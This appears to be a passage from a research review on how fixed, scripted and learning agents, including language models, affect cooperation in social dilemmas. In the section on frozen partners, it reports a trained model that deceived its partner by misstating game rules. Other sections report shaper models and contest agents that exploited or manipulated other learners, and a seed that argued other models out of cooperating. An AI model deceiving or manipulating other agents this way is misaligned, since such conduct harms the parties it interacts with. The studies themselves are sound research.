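Pires and Santos (2024), in *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled a population of 100 in which some agents are artificial and keep a fixed strategy. The rest represent people and switch between always cooperating, always defecting, and cooperating only with good partners. In each encounter, one agent decides whether to help another. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, trained reinforcement learners on this one-sided game and found that learning was only slightly less consistent than in the two-sided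 version. Whether agents copy strategies or learn them by reinforcement probably matters more than whether the game is one-sided or two-sided.

When the benefit of cooperation was only twice its cost, the population mostly defected without fixed agents. Under stern judging and simple standing, making about 5% of the population fixed discriminators led nearly everyone to cooperate. Under image scoring, cooperation peaked and then declined slightly, while under shunning it improved little. When the norm labelled everyone good, cooperation rose only in proportion to the number of fixed agents added, so they had little influence on the others. This norm is a better control than one that labels everyone bad, because the fixed agents cooperate under it.

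By the break-even calculation, a discriminator would benefit from its strategy only if about half the population reciprocated. A 5% share of fixed agents was enough partly because they serve as permanent role models. When Pires and Santos prevented other agents from copying the fixed agents, the effect was weaker but followed the same pattern.

Among the other fixed strategies, unconditional cooperators were exploited, as the theory of best replies would suggest, and left the cooperation of the adaptive agents largely unchanged. A small share of constant defectors destroyed cooperation under every norm, even when its benefits were high. Discriminators with a permanent bad reputation raised cooperation in small numbers but reduced it in larger numbers, because they refused to cooperate with each other. Those with a permanent good reputation raised cooperation under all four informative norms,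 including shunning.

Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, placed fixed bots at random in a network where agents interact only with their neighbours. One kind of bot responds like tit-for-tat, so a neighbour that cooperates gets the payoff for mutual cooperation and one that defects gets the payoff for mutual defection. The other kind is neutral and gives every neighbour a payoff of zero. Normal agents copy successful neighbours but, in the main model, never copy bots.

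If each agent has k neighbours, cooperators make up more than half of the normal agents in the long run when the share of responsive bots exceeds

((c/b)k − 1)/(k − 1)

or zero, if that is larger. For neutral bots, one divides this by c/b. As k grows, the formula for responsive bots approaches c/b, the break-even share for random matching. The table compares these thresholds, assuming four neighbours, with the shares in Pires and Santos's model.

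| Benefit-to-cost ratio | Break-even share, random matching | Pires and Santos, discriminators under stern judging | Fu and colleagues, responsive bots | Fu and colleagues, neutral bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | Some cooperation without any | None needed | None needed |
| 3.5 | 29% | – | 5% | 17% |
| 2 | 50% | About 5% | 33% | 67% |
| 1.1 | 91% | About 15% | 88% | 97% |

The columns measure different things. Pires and Santos's figures mark a change to almost complete cooperation, while those of Fu and colleagues mark only the point where cooperators become a majority. (Pires and Santos's text gives their two shares as 0.05% and 0.15%, but these must be fractions, since 0.05% of 100 agents is less than one agent.)

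Neutral bots increase cooperation, even though they reward nothing, because they separate cooperators from the defectors who would exploit them. Too many bots of either kind reduce cooperation. At a ratio of 3.5, cooperation was highest with bots in 40% to 50% of positions. Beyond that, cooperators could no longer form clusters, and defectors had fewer cooperative neighbours to copy. When bots fill nearly all positions, a normal agent has at most one normal neighbour and copies it however badly it is doing, so cooperation returns to 50%, the level expected by chance. This limit on the useful share of bots results from the way agents copy, so it may not apply to reinforcement learners, which can learn from a bot's responses without any normal neighbours.

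### Seed agents among language models

Seeds that are language models can also influence others by arguing with them. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You Only Align Once*, using a game between two teams of five models. In each of ten rounds, teammates speak in turn and then vote on whether their team will cooperate. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. In three of the rounds, these points are multiplied by three, five and ten respectively.

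To make a seed, Hsing and colleagues fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3-14B on reasoning and dialogue from a larger model, Kimi-K2. They kept examples in which Kimi-K2 cooperated regardless of what the opposing team had done and defended the choice by appealing to everyone's welfare. They discarded examples with reasoning based on retaliation. The seed is therefore closer to a persuasive unconditional cooperator than to a reciprocator. Such an agent would have almost no influence in Pires and Santos's model.

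One seed among four unmodified copies of Qwen3-14B raised cooperation from 24.8% to 62.2% in scenarios it had not been trained on. A team of five seeds reached 95.6%. One seed also raised cooperation among copies of LLaMA-3.1-8B, from about 65% to 92%, while the effect on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B was smaller and more variable. A seed trained with the same method to argue for defecting cut cooperation among LLaMA models from 62% to 13%.

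Fine-tuning in general doesn't explain the result, since five agents fine-tuned on ordinary reasoning problems cooperated only 31% of the time. But a group with one such agent and four unmodified ones cooperated 41% of the time, so some of the apparent effect of one cooperative seed may come from chance or from mixing different models.

Hsing and colleagues tested whether arguments mattered by restricting seeds to stating their votes. Cooperation fell from 62% to 38% with one seed, and from 89% to 50% with three. They conclude that persuasion drives the effect. But three votes are a majority in a team of five, so a team with three seeds would have cooperated every time if the seeds had always voted to cooperate. Either the restriction changed the seeds' own votes, or the figures include an opposing team that defected. The test therefore doesn't cleanly isolate persuasion. Better evidence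 comes from a separate game without voting, in which players chose how much to contribute to a common pool. The unmodified agents' average contribution rose from 58.5 with no seeds to 73.4 with four.

The number of seeds needed depended on how agents communicated. In Hsing and colleagues' teams of 10 or 15 whose members all heard each other, one seed was enough for at least 98% cooperation in both scenarios tested. One seed is 10% of the smaller team and 7% of the larger, well below the 20% threshold they report for these teams.

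Seeds had much less influence in Sugarscape, a simulated world in which 100 agents must trade in pairs to survive. Trades between two neutral agents succeeded 35% of the time without seeds, 30% when seeds made up 40% of the population, and 38% when they made up half. The difference was larger late in the simulation, when the success rate was 18% without seeds and 55% with half the population seeded. Hsing and colleagues also report a 91.5% trade success rate in Sugarscape, but every agent in that population was fine-tuned, so the result isn't evidence that seeds influence others.

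In all these experiments, only the seed's weights changed. An unmodified language model that votes differently after receiving a seed's messages is responding only to the text in its context, so a new copy would start at the original cooperation rate. A Q-learner that has trained with seeds, by contrast, keeps its new value estimates after the seeds are removed.

Hsing and colleagues tested whether cooperation would last by replacing the seeds with unmodified models once a team was cooperating steadily. With three seeds, cooperation fell from 100% to 82.5%, still far above the 24.8% for teams that had never had a seed. With one seed, it fell from 92.6% to 64.3%. Cooperation lasted best in scenarios such as a pandemic, where the story suggests reasons to cooperate.

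They describe this as something between a norm the agents had adopted and one the seeds had merely enforced. But the experiment erased each round's discussion and kept only the outcome of the previous round. The teammates' weights had not changed either, so the seeds could have a lasting effect only through that outcome. The remaining cooperation is therefore more likely a response to a record of recent cooperation than a norm the models had internalised.

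## Language models trained against fixed and learning partners

The models in Hsing and colleagues' teams voted differently only because the text they were given changed. Reinforcement learning instead changes a language model's weights, as it does for smaller agents. Unlike a Q-learner, which starts with arbitrary estimates and has to discover cooperation, a language model has already learned from a huge amount of human writing and often cooperates from the start. Training can therefore remove cooperation as well as create it.

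Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a prisoner's dilemma tournament with 240 classical strategies. The models did about as well as the best of these strategies and played in much the same way. They were nice, meaning slow to defect first, but they also retaliated and forgave.

Not every model behaves this way before training with a partner. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 100-round games in which Llama2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people, while Llama3 was exploitative unless its opponent always cooperated. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also finds differences between providers and model generations. *Coopshift* (2026) finds that post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, makes models less cooperative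 when they are given a long history. Identifying what a model learned from a partner therefore requires knowing how it played before they trained together.

### Three games

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models on three two-player games of ten rounds each. The first is the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. Since this game probably appears in the models' training data, the prompt doesn't name it and calls the moves A and B.

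In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each hat, book or ball is worth either 1 or 10 points to a player, and at least one kind of item is worth more to one player than to the other. Both players see all the values, and each proposes how many of each kind to take. If the proposals add up to more than the supply, the game divides the items in proportion to the amounts proposed.

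Trust-and-Split has only ten coins to divide but adds conversation. Each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, which can be a lie, and then both propose how many coins to take. Players see both hands and proposals before the next round, so they can punish lies and greed.

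The table shows players' average earnings per round when each player either cooperates, by leaving items to whoever values them more, or acts greedily, by asking for everything. The figures for the two splitting games follow from their rules.

| Game | Greedy against a cooperator | Both cooperate | Both greedy | Cooperator against greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
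| Split No-Comm | 141.7 | 127.5 | 82.5 | 68.3 |
| Trust-and-Split | 52.5 | 50 | 27.5 | 25 |

All three are social dilemmas, but a greedy player gains far less in the splitting games. In Trust-and-Split, a player with the losing hand who asks for all the coins gets five of them, worth 5 points, and the partner loses 50 points.

### Self-play removes cooperation

Piche and colleagues first trained models by ordinary self-play with GRPO, which makes a model's moves more likely if they led to a higher return than in comparable games. They grouped games with the same hands or item values for this comparison. They trained only a small set of added weights, known as LoRA adapters.

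Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model initially earned more than the payoff for mutual defection, then gradually fell to it, so training removed their initial cooperation. This is less clear in the splitting games, where the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before becoming greedy, while the Llama and Gemma models scored poorly from the start and moved directly to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the models honestly told each other their hands but still asked for all the coins.

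The standard payoffs can't explain this. Both splitting games would meet the three conditions discussed earlier for cooperation between Q-learners at the discount factors used (assuming an exploration rate of 0.1 for the third condition). This doesn't contradict the Q-learning results, because GRPO is a different algorithm, but it does mean that a large reward for cooperating isn't enough.

Playing against copies of themselves also didn't lead the models to cooperate. Bertrand and colleagues' Q-learners found cooperation because the two copies shared one Q-table and switched to cooperating in the same round. Language models in training sample their moves at random, and each copy samples separately, so one can be greedy while the other cooperates. The greedy copy then gets a high return, and training reinforces its moves.

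Piche and colleagues also tried training against a buffer of past selves, with the model playing an earlier, frozen version of itself in half the games. The buffer alone made no noticeable difference, and all three seeds still ended in greedy play. Adding frozen partners is evidently not enough by itself to produce cooperation, even though random scripts led small networks to cooperate in the mixed-pool experiment. Half the partners were fixed in both cases, but the past selves came from a single run that was becoming greedier, so they probably offered little variety and little reciprocity.

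### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues changed the learning rule to get cooperation. LOLA, the older method that simulates a partner's learning steps, is impractical for language models because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters. They instead adapted Advantage Alignment, which requires less computation and comes from earlier work with small networks.

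The advantage of a move is how much better things turned out after it than expected. Ordinary training reinforces a move in proportion to the player's own advantage. If A₁(t) is the learner's advantage in round t and A₂(t) is its partner's, Advantage Alignment uses instead

A₁(t) + βγA₂(t) × [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …]

The bracket adds up how well the learner has done in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting most. The added term reinforces moves that help the partner if the learner has done well, and moves that hurt the partner if it has done badly. The constant β sets the strength of this effect.

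Suppose that β is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the values used for the prisoner's dilemma, and that cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the learner and +3 for its partner. If the learner's advantage in the previous round was +2, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × (0.9 × 2) × 3, or about +1.4, so training makes cooperating more likely. If the previous advantage was −2, the total is about −3.4, so training makes cooperating less likely. The rule thus favours something like tit-for-tat without anyone scripting that strategy.

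If β is too small, training still produces greedy models. If it is too large, a model can raise the added term by doing badly itself, because its own poor record and the harm to its partner both count as negative, and their product is positive. Piche and colleagues used the smallest values that reliably avoided greed, from 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma to 2 in Trust-and-Split.

The method requires access to the partner's rewards during training, but not afterwards. Access is easy in self-play but may be impossible if the partner belongs to someone else. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for larger groups, in which the learner sums the same term over all the other players.

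### What the trained reciprocators do

For comparison, Piche and colleagues trained unconditional cooperators by rewarding each model for both players' points. The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split for Qwen-2.5-7B models trained in three ways, with eight seeds each.

| Training | Score with its own kind | Score against a greedy model | Greedy model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
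| Own points (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' points | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

As in Coins, the unconditional cooperators do best when paired with each other but lose far more to an exploiter. Against a greedy model, they lose 10 points a round, while the Advantage Alignment models lose 1.3.

The Advantage Alignment models take somewhat more than their share from unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 points to the cooperators' 37.1. The gap is wider in Split No-Comm, at 134 to 102.7. One would expect a model trained for its own return to reciprocate but also to take more when its partner does not retaliate.

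The averages include failed runs. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5 points, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. The models in the failed runs gradually lost the ability to follow the required answer format, which suggests that the training was numerically unstable. Piche and colleagues also tried the method on another model, Olmo3 7B, without adjusting the settings. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps, so the method has so far succeeded with only one family of models.

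Tests that removed one component at a time, with three seeds each, show what the successful runs depended on:

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without past selves | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without grouping similar games | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the Advantage Alignment term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Including past selves made a difference only in Split No-Comm, where training without them led to greedy behaviour. Past selves can therefore help a method that already favours reciprocity, even though they don't produce reciprocity.

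A simpler alternative is to tell an untrained model to play tit-for-tat. This produced roughly the right behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma but no robust cooperation in the splitting games. The instruction "copy the last move" is precise when there are only two moves, but it is harder to follow when the partner can lie or take a little too much.

### Learning from a frozen model

Piche and colleagues then trained new learners against frozen language models in Trust-and-Split. Each learner was a Qwen-2.5-7B model trained with ordinary GRPO to maximize its own points.

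One frozen partner was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. Averaged over three seeds, the learner did badly at first but began to exploit its partner after about 50 training steps, and the gap in their scores kept widening. With OpenAI's GPT-5 nano as the frozen partner, the same thing happened after about 150 steps, though Piche and colleagues ran only one seed because access to that model was limited.

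The learner sometimes cheated by misstating the rules. When it held scissors and its partner held rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and its partner should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such proposals. In one example, its reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility that the other player might be deceiving it. A hand-written script that reacts only to moves can't be deceived this way. The trick may work only on these partners, much as an agent can overfit to one simulated user.

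The other frozen partners were models trained with Advantage Alignment. The new model learned to cooperate with them because it couldn't gain by being greedy. In the earlier matches, a greedy partner earned 30.0 points a round with an Advantage Alignment model, while an unconditional cooperator earned 37.1 and another Advantage Alignment model earned 41.6.

Piche and colleagues averaged the results of this experiment over eight seeds. If the frozen partners came from the same eight runs as before, two of them were greedy. Cooperating with those two would not have been a best reply, but the average doesn't show how those pairs turned out.

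Still, this is the closest to a controlled comparison of partners for language models. The learner, game and algorithm were nearly the same each time, but the learner became greedy with copies of itself, exploitative with a frozen cooperative model, and cooperative with a frozen reciprocator. Lerer and Peysakhovich found the same pattern in Coins, with small networks and fixed teachers. A cooperative starting point therefore doesn't protect a language model from learning to exploit a partner that allows it. The frozen partners also differed in size and training, so it would still be useful to run a test that changes only how readily the partner retaliates.

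The cooperative learner probably hasn't learned to retaliate, by the same reasoning that applied to tit-for-tat. Pairing it with a greedy model after training would show whether it reciprocates or cooperates regardless of what its partner does.

### Changing the reward instead of the partner

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, varied both the partner and the reward. They fine-tuned Gemma2-2b-it, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. They showed the model only the previous round, and it chose between "action1" and "action2". Its partner was either a tit-for-tat script or a second language model that was also learning. Further runs used scripts that played randomly, always defected or always cooperated. Each condition had five seeds and 1,000 updates.

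There were four rewards:

- the model's own payoff
- a "deontological" reward, which subtracts 3 points for defecting against a partner that has just cooperated and otherwise gives nothing
- a "utilitarian" reward, which is the sum of both players' payoffs
- the model's own payoff with the deontological penalty added

When the model was trained to maximize its own payoff against tit-for-tat, it ended up defecting nearly 100% of the time. At these payoffs, cooperation is the best reply to tit-for-tat for any player with a discount factor above 1/3, although Tennant and colleagues call the defection an equilibrium. Sandholm and Crites's simple learners came to cooperate with tit-for-tat, so a language model should be able to as well.

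The likely explanation is the software. Tennant and colleagues used TRL, a library for fine-tuning language models. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, mention that its default version of PPO handles only problems in which each answer earns its own reward and has no later consequences. If Tennant and colleagues' model learned this way, it never connected a defection with the retaliation in the next round. Only the immediate effect of a move would then count:

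| Reward | Gain from defecting if the partner just cooperated | Gain from defecting if the partner just defected | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | +1 | +1 | Always defect |
| Deontological | −3 | 0 | Cooperate with cooperators, otherwise either |
| Utilitarian | −2 | −2 | Always cooperate |
| Own payoff plus penalty | −2 | +1 | Copy the partner's last move |

The results match this table well. With the deontological reward, the model almost never defected against a cooperator. With the utilitarian reward, it reached mutual cooperation. With the combined reward, it avoided defecting against cooperators but cooperated only about half the time overall. These games started from a random history, and two tit-for-tat players who start that way also cooperate about half the time on average.

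The partner made much less difference than the reward. Replacing the fixed partner with a second learning model gave similar results for models trained on their own payoff or on the deontological reward, and slightly more defection for the other two rewards. But this is poor evidence that partners don't matter, since a learner that ignores later payoffs can't learn from a reciprocator. The partner could still affect which situations arose. For example, a model paired with a constant defector almost never faces the deontological penalty, so it has little opportunity to learn the norm.

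Changing the reward could also reverse what a model had learned. Models rewarded for their own payoff for 500 updates became more cooperative over 500 more updates with a deontological or utilitarian reward, though during training they cooperated less than models given that reward throughout. When Tennant and colleagues tested the retrained models afterwards, the models played much like those that had received only the moral reward.

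### Transfer to other games

Tennant and colleagues also tested the models trained against tit-for-tat in four other two-move games, with a random partner and new names for the moves. The deontological policy transferred well. The model almost never defected against a partner that had just cooperated, and mostly defected against one that had just defected.

The utilitarian model cooperated in every game, including one where cooperation lowers the joint payoff it was trained to maximise. In that game, two players get 4 points each if both choose the move labelled as defection and 1 point each if both cooperate. The model had learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation maximises the joint payoff, and it applied the same habit here.

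Other tests suggest that some of the transfer depends on surface features of the prompt. When Tennant and colleagues kept the original action names but swapped their meanings, the selfish model kept choosing "action2", which now meant cooperate, and so appeared moral. Changing the order of either the rows or the columns in the payoff table usually made little difference, but reversing both made the selfish models cooperate about as often as they had previously defected, so they seem to have learned to choose partly by position in the table.

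Behavior learned in the game also carried over to prompts without payoffs. Models trained for their own payoff defected against a cooperator more often than chance when the prompt only mentioned a game and gave the other player's last move. This would be worrying if it happened in more realistic settings, but the names "action3" and "action4" mean little in such a prompt, and a model may be choosing based on their order.

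The untrained model usually failed to give a legal answer to the prompt, so there is no meaningful cooperation rate from before training to compare against. These experiments therefore can't show whether training for the model's own payoff removed an existing tendency to cooperate, as it did in Piche and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma.

### Steering a partner that is still learning

An agent can also try to influence a learning partner by changing what it learns. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested this with a method called ShapeLLM. They used the same small Gemma model and the same payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, but rewrote the training code so that later rounds count.

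Two ordinary learners, given only the previous round, each ended up with 1.00 point a round, the payoff for mutual defection. Garcia Segura and colleagues then replaced one learner with a "shaper". In each trial, the two models played five games of 20 rounds. The ordinary learner updated its weights after every game, while the shaper updated only after all five and was trained to maximise its total over the trial. The shaper was also given a running count of each outcome, so it could track how its partner was changing. This set-up resembles the one in which Meulemans and colleagues' learning-aware agents extorted ordinary learners, but it uses a text summary in place of a recurrent network's memory.

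After training, the shaper averaged 3.96 points a round and the learner 0.10. With these payoffs, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the partner gains 3, so these scores imply that the learner cooperated in nearly every round and the shaper in about 3% of them.

This is much worse for the learner than extortion by a script, which at these payoffs can earn almost 3.67 points before its partner does better by defecting. The shaper exceeded that limit because the learner wasn't playing a best reply. The learner could have raised its score from 0.10 to at least 1 by always defecting.

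The training curves suggest how this came about. Both models cooperated often at first. The shaper then cut its cooperation sharply, held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and later reduced it almost to zero. By then, the learner probably defected too rarely to discover that defecting had become better. If the shaper were frozen at that point and the learner explored enough, the learner should eventually learn to defect, because a frozen partner can't adjust to keep it cooperating.

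Learners that started out more cooperative ended up scoring slightly less. Garcia Segura and colleagues varied the letters that stood for the moves to obtain learners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. These ended with 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07 points a round respectively. The differences are tiny, but the shaper also stopped cooperating sooner with the more cooperative learners, which needed less encouragement.

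The extra information doesn't explain the shaper's success. When an ordinary learner received a count of outcomes within the current game, both players still ended in mutual defection. However, Garcia Segura and colleagues tuned the shaper's training settings for each experiment and left the ordinary learners' settings close to the defaults, so a learner with better settings might resist the shaper more.

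Steering can also help both players if the shaper's rewards favour cooperation. In one version, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the learner's payoffs unchanged. Two ordinary learners with these payoffs still defected, but with a shaper every run reached mutual cooperation, and the ordinary learner earned 2.86 points a round. In the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator but risky otherwise, a shaper raised both players' average from 1.30 to 3.96. The result depends on what the designer rewards the shaper for, and a learner that treats its partner as part of the environment has no defence against a shaper rewarded for exploiting it.

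### Comparisons in other kinds of game

Few experiments directly compare scripted partners with self-play in games where players have partly shared interests. The only one from 2026 appears to be Weis and colleagues' work with small networks. There is more evidence from purely competitive games, but the lessons are different.

*Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) found that self-play was the most effective way to train language models in games such as Connect Four and Kuhn poker. These games are zero-sum, so learning to beat a copy of itself is useful practice for a model and cannot reduce the players' joint payoff. In a social dilemma, the same training teaches both copies to be greedy, which lowers their joint payoff.

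Even in competitive games, training against fixed partners can leave an agent unprepared for opponents that have also been learning. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) trained small agents, not language models, to play a card game and varied how often they faced fixed outside opponents instead of copies of themselves. Training against the fixed opponents produced the best agent against four outsiders (a random player, a rule-based bot and two language models) but one of the weakest against other trained agents.

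Bargaining lies between these cases, since both sides gain from a deal but compete over its terms. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a language model as a buyer. Against a GPT-5.4 seller, training raised the buyer's rate of closing deals from 60.5% to 75% and its average reward from −0.27 to 0.41. More deals can benefit both sides, but the reward measures only the buyer's success, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came at the seller's expense.

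## Tests with partners not met in training

A high score with training partners can mean that an agent has learned to cooperate, or only that it has learned to handle those particular partners. For example, the language model that learned to exploit a frozen GPT-5 nano kept raising its training score, but its strategy may not work on other partners. Harper and colleagues' tournaments have a similar weakness, because the winning strategies had already trained with most of their opponents. A stronger test uses held-out partners, which the agent never met in training.

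### How a held-out test works

In a held-out test, researchers stop training the agent and have it play the same game with new partners. The agent can still react to what these partners do, but its weights no longer change.

The table shows why these tests are needed. It gives a learner's long-run average points per round in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, assuming the learner has settled on a simple best reply to its training partner.

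| Training partner | What the learner does | Tested with always cooperate | Tested with tit-for-tat | Tested with always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Always defects | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always cooperates | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Always defect | Always defects | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Either tit-for-tat or always defect | Cooperates until the partner defects | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Best possible score | – | 5 | 3 | 1 |

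All four learners earn as much as possible with their own training partners, so their weaknesses show up only in tests with other partners. When paired with tit-for-tat, the learner that trained with an unconditional cooperator earns 2 points a round less than it could. When paired with a constant defector, the learner that trained with tit-for-tat earns 1 point a round less than it could.

Scores in such a table are best compared down the columns, where every learner faces the same partner. Comparing them along a row is misleading because some partners are easier to earn points from. For example, the learner trained with a constant defector scores five times as much with an unconditional cooperator as it did in training, but only because the cooperator gives points away.

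With an unconditional cooperator, the learner in the fourth row earns 2 points a round less than it could, but its partner earns 3 points instead of none. Whether this is a failure depends on the purpose of the test. A held-out test that records only the agent's own score will favour agents that exploit unfamiliar partners.

### Melting Pot

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built a suite that tests agents with partners they had not met in training. It had about 85 scenarios in 21 games, including a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, the orchard game and the river-cleaning game Clean Up.

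In most scenarios, the agents under test share the game with a background population they have never met. In "resident" scenarios, they outnumber the background players, and the test is whether they keep cooperating when a few strangers join. In "visitor" scenarios, they are the minority and may have to adapt to how the others already behave.

The background players are frozen partners, some of which also follow a script. Leibo and colleagues trained networks to carry out simple behaviours by rewarding each behaviour directly, then used handwritten rules to switch between them. One resulting player in Clean Up cleans only if others are cleaning.

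The tests covered three kinds of reinforcement learner, each trained for a billion steps per game alongside other learners of the same kind. One version of each learner received its own reward, and the other received the average reward of all the players.

On average, learners trained for the collective reward did worse in the tests than selfish learners. In two coordination games, one of them a stag hunt, two of the three kinds of collective-reward learners did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts but scored closer to random play with unfamiliar partners. They had learned only cooperative strategies, so defectors could exploit them. The pure cooperators in Lerer and Peysakhovich's Coins experiment had the same weakness.

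Exploitation probably doesn't account for the whole difference. A learner that receives the group's average reward has trouble telling which of its actions helped, and it may learn to leave the work to others. Clean Up was an exception. There, only learners trained for the collective reward did significantly better than random play, perhaps because a selfish learner gets nothing directly for cleaning.

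The main score also counts only what the tested agents earn. Leibo and colleagues measured the background players' earnings in scenarios where these players were not outnumbered. The background players earned more on average with agents trained for the collective reward, although those agents earned less themselves.

To estimate the highest possible score in each test scenario, Leibo and colleagues trained other agents directly on those scenarios. These agents did not always score highest, and they did poorly in Clean Up and one version of the orchard game because each maximised its own reward where cooperation was necessary. Agents can therefore compete too much even when they train with the partners they will meet in the test.

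### The Melting Pot contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition that used four of these games. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios, and the organisers prepared 51 others for the final evaluation. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best baseline.

The final test was partly familiar to the teams. During a ten-day practice phase, they received scores on 12 of the 51 scenarios and could use them to adjust their agents. The organisers also suspected afterwards that the final scenarios had been too similar to the public ones.

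A set of handwritten policies, one for each game, took first place. In Clean Up, the winning team's agents lined up along a wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the river became cleaners while the others collected apples. The cleaners switched to collecting apples if they saw enough other players in the water. In a game about claiming territory, the agents began with a fixed sequence of moves. If a neighbour didn't make the same moves, they treated it as an outsider. Harper and colleagues' "handshake" strategies recognised players using the same strategy in much the same way.

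High-scoring teams often left the background players with low scores, and Trivedi and colleagues found that this problem was worse with handwritten policies than with learned ones. In one territory game, two agents from the same team eliminated the only background player and then shared the territory. In a Clean Up scenario, a team's agents got a background reciprocator to start cleaning and then switched to eating apples all the time. A partner that responds to cooperation can still be exploited if it keeps cooperating after the other player stops.

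The winning entry was among the weakest in the prisoner's dilemma. The ranking used an average over all four games, so a team could win by doing very well in a few. The result shows that people can write rules that score well with unfamiliar partners in games they understand, but it doesn't show that these rules make good partners.

One of the top six teams added fixed players to training. Its agents had been learning from a shared reward with no competitors, which led to undesirable behaviour in Clean Up and a berry-planting game. The fixed players were simple ones that gathered food, including a selfish one in Clean Up. The team reported better performance but gave no figures for this change.

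### Language-model agents among strangers

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 25 teams in a later contest that tested language-model agents in written scenarios. The tasks included haggling over fruit, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between villages. Every entry used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams wrote code to manage its memory and reasoning.

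Agents averaged 0.426 in the held-out scenarios, on a scale from the lowest possible score in each scenario to the highest. Only five agents did clearly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour were especially difficult, and each of these requirements lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

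Several entrants reported much higher scores during development than in the final evaluation. They didn't retrain the model, so the drop suggests that designers can overfit their code to familiar scenarios, much as a learner overfits its weights. But the scenarios and the co-players both changed, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of new partners alone.

A second round, in which the top five entries and the baseline played each other, gives better evidence about partners. By Elo rating, which is based on wins and losses, the leader of the first round came last, below the baseline, and the agent that had been fourth won. Some of this change could be noise, since only 24 Elo points had separated first from fourth in the first round, and three other ranking methods put the former leader fourth instead of last. All four methods ranked the same agent first.

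Gemma 2 is a small model from 2024, and it sometimes failed to produce relevant answers. The average score is therefore weak evidence of what current models can do.

### Can models adapt to scripted co-players?

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models in a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 of them to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the total reaches the target of 120, players keep whatever they have left; otherwise, they lose everything with probability p.

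An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. If everyone pays it, each player keeps 20 units for certain. If nobody pays anything, each player keeps 40 × (1 − p) units on average. Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only when p is above one half.

In one experiment, a single model played with five scripted partners. The scripts always gave 0, always gave 2, always gave 4, or copied the group's average from the previous round. The best reply to partners that always give 0 or always give 4 is to give nothing, because the model's contribution can't affect whether the group reaches the target. With the other two scripts, the best reply is to give nothing if p is below one half and exactly the equal share if p is above it.

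The models played a best reply in 186 of 1,000 games, each time by giving the equal share. The design implies that giving the equal share was a best reply in 300 games, including 100 at p = 0.5, where giving nothing was equally good. No model played a best reply in the other 700 games.

This may not be a complete failure to adapt, for two reasons. The models weren't told that their partners were scripted, so early contributions could have been a reasonable way to find out how the others would respond. They were also told that the group "must" reach the target, but not to maximise their own payoffs. In separate games between copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, stating that goal cut the average contribution at zero risk from 18 units to 0.3.

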